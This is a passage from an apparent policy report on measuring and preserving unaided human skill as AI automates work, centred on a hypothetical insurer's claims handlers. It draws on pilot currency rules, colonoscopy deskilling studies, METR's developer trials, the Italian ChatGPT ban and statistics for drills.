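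The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, opposed the extension. It said that errors were increasing, that some airlines' software could not track the new deadlines, and that unqualified pilots were flying passengers as a result. It had also found airlines applying the landing extension to the same pilot more than once. The FAA replied that it knew of no systematic data showing unqualified pilots or an unacceptable risk.

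During the pandemic, the FAA treated required landings that pilots made late as though they had made them in the month they were due. The number of pilots counted as current could therefore stay the same while pilots practiced less, so that number would not have shown the pandemic's effect on practice.

Some pilots seemed out of practice during the pandemic. One forgot to release the parking brake before a tow and damaged the towing vehicle, and another needed three attempts to land on a windy day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airline pilots making in-flight errors say they’re ‘rusty’ because of pandemic* (2021). Rajee Olaganathan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University searched a US database of voluntary safety reports and found one linked to poor proficiency in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the next eight months, all about landing, according to Fortune (2021). Ten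 reports are few, and pilots may have been more willing to blame lack of practice once people were discussing it.

The change was larger in airline data, where the rate of unstable approaches, in which pilots typically come in too fast or with too little thrust, rose from 13 or 14 per 1,000 flights to more than 35 in May 2020. AviationPros' *Airline Pilots Making In-Flight Errors Say They're 'Rusty' Because of Pandemic* attributes these figures to the airlines' trade association, which said the rate had returned to normal by early 2021. Lack of practice may explain only part of the increase, since EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, linked unstable approaches to the unusual approach paths aircraft flew during the pandemic. The FAA noted in September 2020 that there were still far fewer flights than before, so the rate may have recovered before pilots' practice did.

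### A draft rule for claims handlers

Many skilled occupations have no recency rule. For example, *Impact of cessation of regular cataract surgery during the COVID pandemic* notes that UK eye surgeons had no official criteria for resuming routine operations after a nine-month pause. The insurer would also have to write its own rule, and could combine the three borrowed elements of recent practice, a supervised return and a test.

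| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Recent practice | Settle 20 urgent claims without AI in any 90 days, including five disputed ones |
| Return after a lapse | Settle ten claims under a current handler, including one with missing documents and one suspected fraud |
| Annual test | Settle 30 old claims without AI, some with planted errors, and make no more than one mistake |
| Long absence | Repeat the full certification after a year without an unaided claim |

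The rule counts claims rather than hours because hours could include time spent watching AI. The window moves forward daily, so handlers cannot go more than five months between bursts of practice. Software should assign the claims at random within each type, or handlers would choose easy ones. Unlike under the reactor rules, supervising a colleague would not count as practice, because the insurer needs people who can settle claims themselves.

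No evidence supports the figure of 20 claims per quarter. Copying the pilots' rule would give three, and copying the reactor operators' seven shifts would give 28, at four claims a day. Both industries chose their numbers for very different work, so neither is a better starting point than the other. Twenty claims would take each handler five working days a quarter. The 60 handlers would together process 1,200 claims, less than 1% of what the insurer settles in that time.

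The 90-day limit is also arbitrary. If claims handling resembles flying, staff might still do routine data entry well after a long break, while the judgement they need for disputed injury claims might fade within months. The insurer could then set a shorter limit for disputed claims, but it would need its own test results to know whether the comparison with flying holds.

Even setting the pass mark involves a tradeoff between failing competent handlers and passing those who need retraining. Suppose a competent handler makes an error in 2% of claims and one who needs retraining makes an error in 10%. If errors are independent, their chances of passing a 30-claim test are as follows.

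| Errors allowed | Competent handler passes | Handler who needs retraining passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 4% |
| 1 | 88% | 18% |
| 2 | 98% | 41% |

Allowing no errors would fail nearly half the competent handlers, while allowing two would pass about four in ten of those who need retraining. A longer test would separate the groups better, but 30 claims already take seven and a half working days. Colleagues could also recheck the 80 claims each handler settles as practice in a year, which would provide more evidence with no extra work for the handler.

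The FAA's warning about quotas applies to this draft, since the insurer would be setting one without validated evidence. Having no quota would be worse, because handlers might never settle a claim unaided unless a rule required it, whereas pilots make takeoffs and landings as part of their normal work. The insurer should treat the 20 claims as the minimum for staying on the list and use the tests to judge competence.

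Applying the rule could immediately lower the number of certified people. If 12 of the 60 handlers had not settled enough claims, the insurer should report 48 current handlers and 12 lapsed ones. The 48 could settle 192 claims a day, or 48% of the minimum service. Managers might reasonably grant extensions or let lapsed handlers help in an emergency, but they should still list those handlers as lapsed. Otherwise the insurer would repeat the FAA's practice of recording late landings as on time.

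The insurer must also avoid letting too many handlers lapse at once, because only current handlers can supervise a lapsed handler's return. Suppose 50 of the 60 had lapsed and each current handler could supervise one person at a time. A lapsed handler requalifies by completing ten supervised claims, which takes two and a half days, and can then supervise others. The number of current handlers would rise from 10 to 20, then to 40, and reach 60 after a third round. This would take seven and a half of the ten working days the insurer tolerates below its minimum service, and supervisors would have less time to settle claims themselves. With only three current handlers at the start, requalifying everyone would take five rounds, or twelve and a half working days, which is over the limit.

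The insurer could eventually replace some of its arbitrary numbers with ones based on evidence. It could randomly assign handlers to settle 10, 20 or 40 unaided claims a quarter and compare their test results after a year. With 20 handlers in each group and 30 test claims per handler, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% would mean about 24 errors instead of 12, which is barely enough to rule out chance. Several insurers could get a clearer answer by using the same test and pooling their results.

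## How fast unaided skill fades and what it takes to keep it

The insurer's draft rule requires 20 unaided claims in any 90 days, but the right number depends on how quickly handlers lose the skill. That rate also determines how long a certificate or a drill result stays accurate.

Suppose handlers who stop settling claims unaided lose 2% of their unaided output each month. After a year they would work at about 78% of their certified speed (0.98¹²). The insurer would still list 60 certified handlers, but they could settle only 188 urgent claims a day instead of 240, so actual coverage would be 47%, not the reported 60%.

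The same rate gives the certificate an expiry date. If the insurer wants handlers to keep at least 90% of their certified speed, it has to retest them after

ln(0.90) ÷ ln(0.98) ≈ 5.2 months

A certificate would last more than ten months if skill faded by 1% a month, but only two months if it faded by 5% a month. These rates are invented, and evidence from other fields supports very different ones.

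### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The date determined whether the AI was on or off, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

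The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

Whether AI caused the fall is disputed, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Bauer (2026) reports in *The Institutional Window* that the article now carries a correction restoring an omitted variable, the reason for each colonoscopy. Adjusting for that variable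 is of limited help, because the reason was unknown for 37% of the patients.

The doctors may also have been busier. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before the change and 1,382 after it, with and without AI, despite leaving out the first 100 at each centre. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned against blaming AI alone.

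van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept the result but call it "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may give more attention to other parts of the examination. That may be good for patients while the AI is on, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to switch it off. The letter therefore recommends regular practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that rigorous trials should now test whether the effect is real.

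They also warn in their reply that if doctors get worse at working without AI, comparing days with and without it will exaggerate how much it helps. The insurer would overestimate its AI's benefit in the same way if it compared the AI with handlers who had not settled a claim in two years.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

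| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases after adjustment for patient differences. A moderate loss is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so that group's final figure comes mostly from the other four.

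The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians stopped using it and worked unaided for weeks or months. If the Polish doctors had got into the habit of waiting for the AI's markings, a few weeks without AI might have broken that habit. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when they had AI help.

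The insurer needs to know whether its handlers have formed a habit or lost a skill, because they can drop a habit in days but may need weeks of training to regain a skill. It could find out by recording the errors on each claim during a drill. If handlers make many mistakes on their first ten claims and few on the next thirty, they have probably kept the skill.

Other medical evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A study by Okumura and colleagues concerns colonoscopy with AI assistance, so its results cannot show what doctors would find without the AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, nevertheless draws a reassuring conclusion from that study.

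### People who never learned the work unaided

Experiments with learners give clearer results, and *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) summarizes two of them. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers who used AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school students an unrestricted AI tutor. The students solved more problems while they had it, but after losing it they scored below classmates who had never used it. A second version of the tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, did not have this effect.

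These people had never fully acquired the skill, so they had not lost it. An insurer that trained new handlers alongside AI could therefore certify fewer of them than it expected, even if its experienced staff forgot nothing.

### Skill decay without AI

Older research on skill decay measures how much skill people lose when they stop doing a task altogether. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. The loss grew from almost nothing immediately after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. After a loss that large, the average person would score lower than about 92% of the group did originally.

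People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks requiring accuracy than on those requiring speed. This fits the finding that airline pilots kept their hand-flying skills better than their ability to navigate. If the insurer timed handlers without checking their decisions, it could miss the problem, because they might work almost as fast as before but make more mistakes.

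A handler who supervises an AI still reads claims every day, unlike someone who has stopped completely, so the meta-analysis may overstate how much skill supervisors lose. It is a better guide for people who have moved to other jobs and whom the insurer hopes to call back.

### Forgetting in whole organizations

Organizations can lose the ability to do a job even if many of their employees stay. Bauer notes that operations researchers established this long before AI, and the two standard studies come from shipbuilding and aircraft manufacturing.

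Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied US shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Shipyards needed less labour per ship as they gained experience, but recent experience helped far more than older experience. By one of their estimates, a yard kept only about 75% of its experience each month, which would leave about 3% after a year without production. Peter Thompson later used fuller shipyard records and found a much slower loss.

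Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner and found that labour hours per aircraft rose again after the company cut output. Benkard's estimate implies that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience a month, so 61% would remain after a year.

An organization that loses 39% of its experience loses less than 39% of its output. If each doubling of experience cuts the labour per unit by 20%, an organization with 61% of its former experience needs about 17% more labour per unit than before, and one with 3% needs about three times as much as before. The insurer's handlers would settle 3.4 claims a day in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

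Neither figure can be applied directly to an insurer, because the factories had slowed production rather than automating it. The estimates can also include the effect of experienced workers leaving. If an insurer has already projected how many certified handlers will leave, subtracting the full rate of organizational forgetting as well would count some of the loss twice.

The closest case to losing an AI is a firm that stopped using software that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2018). Its accountants discovered that they no longer understood the work well enough to do it, and they had to relearn it. Nobody had noticed the loss while the software was producing correct accounts.

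In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) cites this research to argue that removing a system does not restore the human ability it displaced. An organization may also be short of skilled staff, and those who remain may have lost confidence in their judgement. However, one case is not enough to estimate how quickly skill is lost.

### Why a firm pays for practice, and when it stops

Keeping people in practice costs money, and Singh and colleagues model when a firm would choose to pay. Their firm has an AI that completes a fraction *a* of its tasks correctly when it works and fails with probability *p*. When it fails, a worker does the job alone and completes a smaller fraction, *s*. The firm chooses *h*, the worker's level of involvement, from 0 (the AI does everything it can) to 1 (full involvement). Expected output is

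(1 − *p*) × [*a* − *d* × *h* × (*a* − *s*)] + *p* × *s*

where *d* is how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result. Suppose the AI gets 90% of claims right and a handler gets 60%, the AI fails 10% of the time, and *d* is 0.5. With no involvement, the firm completes 87 claims in 100 correctly. With *h* at 0.4 it completes about 82, because a less accurate handler is changing some of the AI's decisions.

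In a single period the firm would therefore leave everything to the AI. It has a reason to involve the worker only if there is a second period, when a more skilled worker would complete more tasks during AI failures. Dividing the cost of involvement by the skill it builds gives the least the firm must expect the AI to fail in future before practice is worth paying for:

future failure rate > *d* ÷ [*b* × (*f* × *p* + *g*)]

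Here *f* is the learning rate, *g* is the rate of skill loss, *p* is today's failure rate, and *b* is the present value of a dollar earned next period. In one illustration, Singh and colleagues use *d* = 0.05, *b* = 0.95, *f* = 0.5, *g* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.45, which gives a threshold of about 10%. If the firm expects the AI to fail less often than that, it stops paying for practice. Skilled workers also earn higher wages, so the real threshold would be higher.

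In the model, a firm whose workers cannot leave spends most on practice for the least skilled, since they gain the most, and stops once they are good enough to act as a fallback. If workers can leave, some will prefer a job that builds their skills, which gives the firm another reason to offer practice, especially to its more skilled staff. But the firm may also lose workers whose practice it has paid for. If workers care little about whether a job builds their skills, the firm provides less practice when they can leave than when they cannot.

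This calculation includes only the firm's revenue and wages, not the harm to customers whose claims go unpaid. It also assumes that the AI fails at a steady rate, whereas a supplier might provide a nearly perfect model for three years and then withdraw it for good. An insurer could follow this calculation, stop all practice, and exceed its impact tolerance the first time a supplier withdrew a model. This is a good argument for regulators to require unaided practice, because a firm's own incentive to provide it weakens as the AI improves.

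### The minimum share of work

The same model gives the level of involvement that keeps a worker's skill constant. In each period the worker gains and loses skill as follows:

gain = *f* × *h* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*a* − *s*)

loss = *g* × (1 − *h*) × (1 − *p*) × (*a* − *s*)

The gain includes *p* because the model assumes that workers practise independently when the AI fails. The loss grows with 1 − *h*, the part of the work they leave to the AI. Setting the two equal and cancelling the factors they share leaves *f* × *h* × *p* = *g* × (1 − *h*), and therefore

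*h* = *g* ÷ (*f* × *p* + *g*)

If people forget as fast as they learn (*g* = *f*), then to stay skilled they must work 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. People have fewer failures to learn from when the AI is better, so they must work more cases themselves.

Bauer applies the formula to five occupations and gets minimum shares ranging from 75% for software development and auditing to 92% for radiology. These figures are illustrations, since Bauer chose the learning and forgetting rates largely by judgement and used the disputed colonoscopy study to justify a high forgetting rate in radiology.

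The share applies to each person's own work, not to the organization's total. If the insurer's 60 handlers spent 91% of their time settling claims, they would settle about 218 a day, or 11% of the usual 2,000, and the AI could still settle the other 89%. The insurer could therefore meet the requirement with a small team that works almost entirely without AI.

The formula also depends on the assumption that people learn nothing when the AI is right. Bauer tests this by letting them learn some fraction *c* as much from checking a correct answer as from dealing with a failure. The minimum share becomes

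*h* = *g* ÷ (*f* × [*p* + *c* × (1 − *p*)] + *g*)

| Learning when the AI is right, compared with a failure | *g* = *f*, AI fails 10% | *g* = *f*, AI fails 1% | *g* = *f*/10, AI fails 10% | *g* = *f*/10, AI fails 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99% | 50% | 91% |
| A quarter as much | 75% | 80% | 24% | 28% |
| Half as much | 65% | 66% | 15% | 17% |
| As much | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |

Even a little learning from correct answers removes much of the effect of reliability. In the bottom row reliability makes no difference at all.

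Bauer believes that *c* is close to zero and cites a mammogram-reading experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. This is strong evidence that people defer to AI, but the experiment didn't measure how much they learn by checking correct answers.

*c* probably depends on what "involvement" means. A handler who glances at the AI's settlement and approves it may learn almost nothing, which is the top row. A handler who settles the claim with the AI off has to do all the reasoning, whether or not the AI would have got it right, and is much closer to the bottom row if someone points out their mistakes. An hour of unaided work should therefore preserve far more skill than an hour of review.

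The ratio of the forgetting rate to the learning rate matters as much as *c*, and nobody has measured it for claims handling. The insurer's draft rule would have each handler work unaided for about five of the roughly 64 working days in any 90-day period, or 8%. That is nearly enough if handlers learn ten times as fast as they forget and every unaided claim counts as full practice. It is far too little if the two rates are equal.

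The insurer can find the minimum amount of practice without estimating either rate. It is the smallest amount at which test results stop falling in the trial suggested for its recency rule.

### A threshold beyond which skill does not return

In the fallback model, people can always regain a skill with enough practice. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose that dependence on AI can become practically irreversible. In their model, skill *H* and the share of work delegated to AI, *D*, both range from 0 to 1, and skill changes at the rate

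*r* × (*H* + 0.01) × (1 − *H*) × (1 − *D*) − *k* × *H* × *D*

Skill grows through learning, at rate *r*, and declines through forgetting, at rate *k*. Learning depends on existing skill, so people who have lost nearly all of theirs relearn very slowly even if they stop delegating to the AI. People also delegate more as the AI's ability exceeds their own, which speeds up the loss.

In simulations, skill stays above 0.80 as long as the AI's ability is below 0.80 on the same scale, but falls to 0.16 when the AI's ability reaches 0.90. Skill drops most steeply when the AI's ability is about 0.85, which Park and colleagues call a critical threshold.

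The data behind this are weak. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in each of four fields from a single measured decline, and almost any curve can fit one data point. For colonoscopy, they calculated a loss of 2% a week from the disputed Polish result. At that rate, detection would fall from 28% to about 10% after a year with no relearning, but the Norwegian trial found no comparable drop. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, but used internet adoption as the measure of delegation, so the fit is not evidence about AI. No data show the threshold itself, which Park and colleagues describe as a hypothesis.

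Their estimate of the benefit of practice needs the same caution. In the simulation, people who do 20% of tasks without AI have 92% more skill than they would otherwise, but that is an increase from 0.16 to 0.31, less than a third of full skill. Even doing 40% of tasks without AI raises it only to 0.53. An insurer that adopted one AI-free day a week because of the 92% figure could find that its staff retained much less skill than it expected.

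To test for a threshold, researchers would have to track people's unaided skill as their AI improved and check whether those who lost the most skill recovered more slowly. Until someone does this, the insurer has no reason to treat 0.85 as a safety limit. It still makes sense to retest handlers soon after installing a better model, because they are likely to leave more of the work to it.

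## Setting a baseline and following the measures over years

When the insurer retests handlers after installing a better model, it can detect a decline only if it has an earlier result for comparison. The most useful one is a baseline, a record of how people performed the work before AI took it over. This record is easy to make while people still do the work but hard to reconstruct afterwards.

A baseline needs a date, fixed definitions, and a record of output, error rates, staffing and procedures. If an insurer records only "five claims per handler per day", a reader ten years later can't tell whether that included overtime or claims that customers later reopened. The insurer should also keep the instructions its handlers followed, because new rules can make claims slower to settle even when a handler's skill hasn't changed.

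Output should be measured by the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains from AI coding tools had translated only partly into released software. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not. The insurer should therefore count correctly settled claims rather than documents read or letters drafted.

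What the unit measures can also change. Kwa (2026) uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. To estimate how much more productive researchers had become, Kwa had to assume that each line of code was as good as before 2025 and that the code was no wordier. The meaning of a "claim" could change in the same way if the AI started recording one car accident as three claims.

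Many organizations can still record work done without AI as it happens. In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, more than 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work manually (Lichtenberg, 2026). They presumably chose tasks that suited manual work, so their results would not represent other tasks.

### Reconstructing a baseline from old records

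If the insurer kept no baseline, it can reconstruct one from records of the last 12 months before it introduced AI. The case log should show the number of claims closed each day, and old rosters should show the number of handlers at work. Dividing claims by handlers gives the daily output per person. To estimate the error rate, today's handlers can recheck a random sample of files closed during those 12 months.

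Some gaps in the records make past performance look better than it was. If the rosters list 400 handlers but leave out 50 temporary workers, then 450 people settled the 2,000 claims, an average of 4.4 a day each instead of 5. The decline to today's 4 is then 10%, not 20%. Unrecorded overtime has the same effect. Old error rates can also look too low if the log includes only mistakes that customers complained about.

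Other gaps make past performance look slower than it was. Handlers who spent a fifth of each day answering the telephone settled their five claims in the other four fifths, which is a rate of 6.25 claims per full day. That rate is the fairer comparison for a drill in which handlers only settle claims.

Changes in the mix of claims can mislead even if the records are complete. Suppose a simple claim takes one hour and a disputed one takes four. If one claim in five is disputed, the average claim takes 1.6 hours, and a handler settles five in an eight-hour day. If the AI then takes more of the simple claims, so that one in three of those left for people is disputed, the average rises to two hours and output falls to four a day. That would account for the insurer's whole decline even if the handlers had lost no skill.

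The insurer could avoid this problem by having current handlers settle 200 of the old claims again, without AI and without seeing the original decisions. Because the claims would be the same, a change in the mix could not explain the result. The work would take about 50 working days in total. Handlers would have to apply the rules in force at the time, and the old log may not show how long each claim took. Until then, the insurer should publish its baseline as a range of 4.4 to 6.25 claims a day and label it as reconstructed.

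### METR's missing tasks

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has found that unaided work becomes harder to measure as people come to depend on AI. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect had changed.

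The second trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 software projects. Developers described each task before starting it. METR then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for that task, and the developers recorded how long it took. Comparing the two groups of tasks should have shown how much time AI saved.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
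|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) published these results in February but called them an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers had declined to take part. They did not want to do half their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks they had chosen themselves. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed, but it believes the main reason was that developers expected more from AI.

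In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if METR disallowed AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks.

Recorded times were unreliable too, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of the agents' transcripts as an alternative. This analysis could show what the agents did, but not how long the same work would take people without them.

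METR thinks the missing people and tasks probably made AI look less helpful than it was, and a reanalysis of its data supports this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI made developers 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. If developers were more likely to withhold those tasks, the overall estimate would be too low.

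The same bias makes people look too capable without AI when an employer measures reversibility. Suppose six of ten tasks take 2 hours each by hand and the other four take 20 hours each, for an average of 9.2 hours. If staff withhold the four long tasks, the measured average is 2 hours, and the employer would plan for less than a quarter of the labour it needs. The bias is likely to grow as AI improves, because people will have more tasks they would rather not do by hand.

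### Which remedies an employer could use

METR lists six other ways to study the question. An employer could adapt most of them.

| METR's option | Use for an employer |
|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Hold a one-week trial and pay a bonus for taking part |
| Observational data | Use logs to find the tasks that people always give to AI |
| Questionnaires | Ask staff which tasks they avoid doing without AI |
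| Fixed tasks | Have everyone settle the same set of old claims |
| Tests of AI agents | None, because they measure the AI and not the staff |
| Assigning people, not tasks, to work with or without AI | Choose handlers at random for an AI-free week |

Fixed tasks are the best choice for the insurer because handlers cannot withhold the hard ones. METR warns that assigning people, rather than individual tasks, to work without AI would lead more of them to refuse and would make real differences harder to detect. An employer can limit refusals by making the week without AI part of the job, but it would still need many handlers to get a clear result.

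Even if the employer requires them to work without AI, handlers could call in sick, leave difficult claims for the following week or secretly use a chatbot. The insurer should therefore publish how many claims it assigned, how many of those the handlers started and how many they finished. An average completion time would leave out someone like the METR developer who finished none of the AI-free tasks.

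### Trials, samples and interruptions

Repeated measurements can come from AI-off trials, random samples of everyday work, or unplanned interruptions. In an AI-off trial, people work without AI for a planned period or on a planned sample of tasks so that the organization can measure their output.

Barry (2026), in *If Your AI Tools Disappeared Tomorrow, Would Anyone Notice?*, quotes consultant Dustin Engel, who advises choosing five to ten workflows in which AI affects revenue, risk or customers, running them without the tool for a set period, and measuring the difference. Suitable measures include time per case, amount of rework and how often staff pass a case to someone more senior. Barry reports that most organizations do not track these systematically.

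Some firms already have AI-free days, but for a different purpose. No AI Fridays, a campaign by the head of the software project htmx, encourages programmers to write code by hand once a week to keep their skills. Friday's output would not measure work without AI, because the campaign allows AI tools that review code and programmers could finish their hardest tasks with AI on Thursday.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a small study, shows how people adapt to a short trial. The researchers asked 11 frequent users of language models in South Korea to give them up for four working days, and excluded one who did not comply. Some of the other ten put tasks off until the study ended or accepted lower quality than usual. Participants often underestimated how long work would take, and at least one worked overtime to adjust. Most were students, so their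 habits may differ from those of claims handlers. Still, the insurer should record overtime and errors during a trial and count the work people postpone until afterwards.

Random samples of daily work are harder to prepare for. The insurer's draft recency rule would provide one, because software would randomly assign handlers about 4,800 unaided claims a year. Rechecking a quarter of them would take about 300 working days a year. If errors were independent, those roughly 1,200 claims would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of about 3.3% the next year. Liu and colleagues suggest periodic unaided tasks, especially for less experienced workers, to see whether AI is speeding up their learning or masking a loss of skill. The insurer should therefore report newer handlers' results separately.

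The insurer would still need drills or real interruptions to find out whether it had enough people.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

In the best-studied interruption, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from April 1, 2023 until late that month. Researchers could compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries using GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every change.

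*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied more than 8,000 users. Among those who listed an employer or other organization, the likelihood of releasing a finished version of software fell by about 50% in the first two business days, then recovered. The other measures of output did not change significantly.

A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with a larger study that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared four working days before the ban with four after it for more than 36,000 users. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. But a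 user's chance of resolving a reported problem on a given day fell by about a third.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) argue that four days are too short, because software projects go through longer cycles of design, coding and testing. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, as measured by new projects, code changes and proposals to add code.

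The same ban therefore appeared to halve output, leave it unchanged or reduce it slightly, depending on the measure, the users and the period. If the insurer waited until after an outage to choose its measure, it could find one to support almost any conclusion. It should choose the measure in advance and, if possible, compare the affected staff with a similar group that kept its AI.

None of these results measures work without any AI, because the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in Italian searches for software that could get around the block, though Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they probably had little effect on their results. ChatGPT was only about four months old, so the programmers had recently done all their work without it. People who have relied on AI for years could lose far more output.

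### Telling a trend from chance

Drill results vary even when nothing has changed, because some days bring harder claims or a less experienced team. Suppose ten handlers hold a drill each quarter, and the insurer records how many hours they take to reach their certified pace of 40 claims a day. The times vary with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. The smallest difference between two yearly averages that stands out from chance, at the usual 95% level, is

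1.96 × 30% × √(2 ÷ 4) ≈ 42%

The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both years' averages, and the 4 is the number of drills in each year. If the average rose from 10 hours to 13, the insurer could not tell whether the handlers had become slower. But it should not report "no change" either, because the result is compatible with anything from a 12% improvement to a 72% deterioration.

More drills help, and so does following a steady trend for longer.

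| Drills a year | Smallest detectable change between two years | Smallest detectable steady change per year, over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 19% |
| 4 | 42% | 9% |
| 12 | 24% | 5% |
| 52 | 12% | 3% |

These thresholds are optimistic because they assume that drills are independent and that the insurer already knows how much their results vary. If it had to estimate the variation from the same eight drills, the 42% threshold would rise to about 52%. Even with a known variation, a real change of 42% would pass the test only about half the time. The change would have to be about 59% to have an 80% chance of being detected.

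Making the drills more alike can take less effort than holding more of them. If the insurer used the same mix of claims every time and this halved the variation to 15%, four drills would be as informative as 16 were before.

Software companies have the same difficulty with real incidents. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, uses simulations to show that average recovery time is poorly suited to judging trends. The insurer will probably have far fewer incidents than a large software company, so it should describe each one rather than average them.

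A count of certified people does not need such a test. If it falls from 60 to 54, the insurer has six fewer certified people, and managers should not dismiss the change as noise.

### Drills that stop before the minimum

Managers sometimes have to stop a drill before people reach the required output. They then know only that reaching it would have taken longer than the drill lasted. Statisticians call such a result "censored".

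Suppose three drills reached the target after 6, 9 and 12 hours, and managers stopped two others after 10 and 16 hours. Leaving out the unfinished drills gives an average of 9 hours, and counting them as finished when they stopped gives 10.6. Both figures are too low, and the insurer will appear to be doing better the more often managers stop slow drills early.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, correctly accounts for the unfinished drills. Four of the five drills (80%) are still running after 6 hours, and three (60%) are after 9 hours. The drill stopped at 10 hours then leaves the calculation, so two remain. One of them reaches the target at 12 hours, which halves the 60% to 30%. The estimated median is therefore 12 hours, when the share still running first falls below half.

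This works only if the decision to stop had nothing to do with how the drill was going. If managers stopped the 10-hour drill because the handlers were struggling, the true median is probably longer than the estimate. The insurer should set a time limit before each drill and record why any drill stopped early. If more than half the drills reach the limit unfinished, it should report the median as longer than the limit, for example "more than 16 hours".

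### A reporting schedule with triggers

Tracking the figures is of little use if nobody has to act on them. In nuclear power, the NRC ties ranges of its performance indicators to different levels of response, from no additional oversight to specific regulatory action. The insurer could adopt a similar system.

| When | What to report | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Certified people who are current, and coverage | Coverage below 100% | Certify more people or have people handle more urgent claims |
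| Quarterly | All drills, including unfinished ones, and new AI dependencies | Two missed targets in eight quarters | Find the cause and repeat the drill within a month |
| Yearly | All four measures, with the baseline | Time to manual operation above half the impact tolerance | The board approves a plan and a deadline |
| After a real interruption | Output, errors and time at each stage | Recovery slower than in drills | Revise the estimates that rely on drills |

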